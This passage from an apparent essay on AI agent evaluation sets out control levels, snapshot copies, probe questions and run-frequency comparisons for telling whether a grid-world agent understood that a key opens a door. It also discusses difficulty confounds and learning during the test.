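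A companion level has the same layout, but the door is already open, so the key is useless. Finally, the evaluator asks, "What does the door need before it opens?" A separate copy of the agent answers, so that the question can't give the players a hint.

All the copies should be made from the agent as it was just before it began the original level, so that they have what it knew then but nothing it learned from the win. The table shows the expected behavior of each kind of agent.

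| Class of the original success | Locked door, key off the route | Open door, useless key | What does the door need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, with the rule unknown | Goes straight to the door and pushes it | Goes straight to the exit | A push, or no idea |
| Exploratory | Often visits the key first | Visits the key about as often | Several guesses |
| Intended, out of a habit of collecting items | Fetches the key first | Fetches the key anyway | Something vague, such as "an item" |
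| Intended, on the false account of a floor switch | Goes to the key first | Goes straight to the exit | Someone has to step on the switch |
| Intended, on an adequate account | Fetches the key first | Goes straight to the exit | The player has to be carrying the key |

No single test separates all five. The locked level identifies the agent that knew nothing about the key, and the open door identifies the collector. A curious agent acts like a collector at first, but it should lose interest once it has seen what the key does, so a second level with a useless key would help tell them apart.

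An agent that believes the key works as a switch for the door makes the same moves as one that understands the key must be carried there. Only their answers to questions differ, and an agent may not act on what it says, so a test of behaviour would be better. The evaluator could add a cell that makes the player drop whatever it is carrying, place it on one of the shortest routes from the key to the door, and tell both agents what it does. Only the agent that understands the key must be carried has a reason to go around the cell.

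The evaluator should run each level many times and compare how often the agent behaves the same way. Suppose the agent fetches the key before touching the door in 18 of 20 runs when the door is locked, and fetches it in 3 of 20 when the door is open. The difference between 90 and 15 per cent is strong evidence that the agent goes to the key because the door is locked. If the counts were 18 and 16, a habit of fetching keys regardless of the door would explain nearly all of the fetches.

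Testing a second set of copies, saved just after the original win, shows what the agent learned from winning. If the earlier copies go straight to the door and the later ones fetch the key, the agent probably got the key by accident and then worked out the rule. A tester who used only the later copies would mistake that accident for a plan. Even tests of the earlier copies show only what the agent tends to do, so they can't rule out that it misread the grid on the winning run.

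### Harder levels and learning during the test

An agent that fails an altered level may still have understood the rule, because the altered level may be harder. In the locked level above, the agent has to move away from the door before it can open it, which takes more planning than picking up a key along the way. The trap-tube studies had the same problem. According to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, great apes did better when a wider tube gave them more freedom in using the stick. Martin-Ordas and Call describe seven rooks that solved two versions of a tube with one working and one harmless trap. Only one also solved versions that looked different, but these contained unfamiliar parts, which may have put the other birds off.

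One remedy is to tell some copies of the agent the rule and compare them with the rest. If 95 per cent of the informed copies fetch the key first and only 30 per cent of the others do, the others probably lacked the rule. If the figures are 40 and 30 per cent, the level is too hard to be a good test of understanding. Arghal and colleagues had this problem when they hid most of the grid until the agent had explored it. Even GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. The team left this version out of the main study because they could not tell whether the agents lacked the ability or weren't pursuing the goal.

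An agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason, by learning the rule while being tested. It may push the locked door, see that it stays shut, look around and fetch the key. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) measures how large this effect can be in a system that learns to predict what its actions do in unfamiliar games. Without the learned predictions, the system scored 0.17 on the efficiency measure used for ARC-AGI-3. It scored 0.21 with predictions that stayed fixed during the test, and 0.52 when it could continue learning. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning during the test.

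Freezing a language model's parameters would not prevent this, because the model can also learn from the observations in its prompt. The evaluator should therefore judge the agent by what it does before it first touches the door, since a failed push reveals part of the rule. The evaluator should also use a fresh copy of the agent for each level, because an agent that has just needlessly carried a key to an open door may leave the next key behind, even if the next door is locked.
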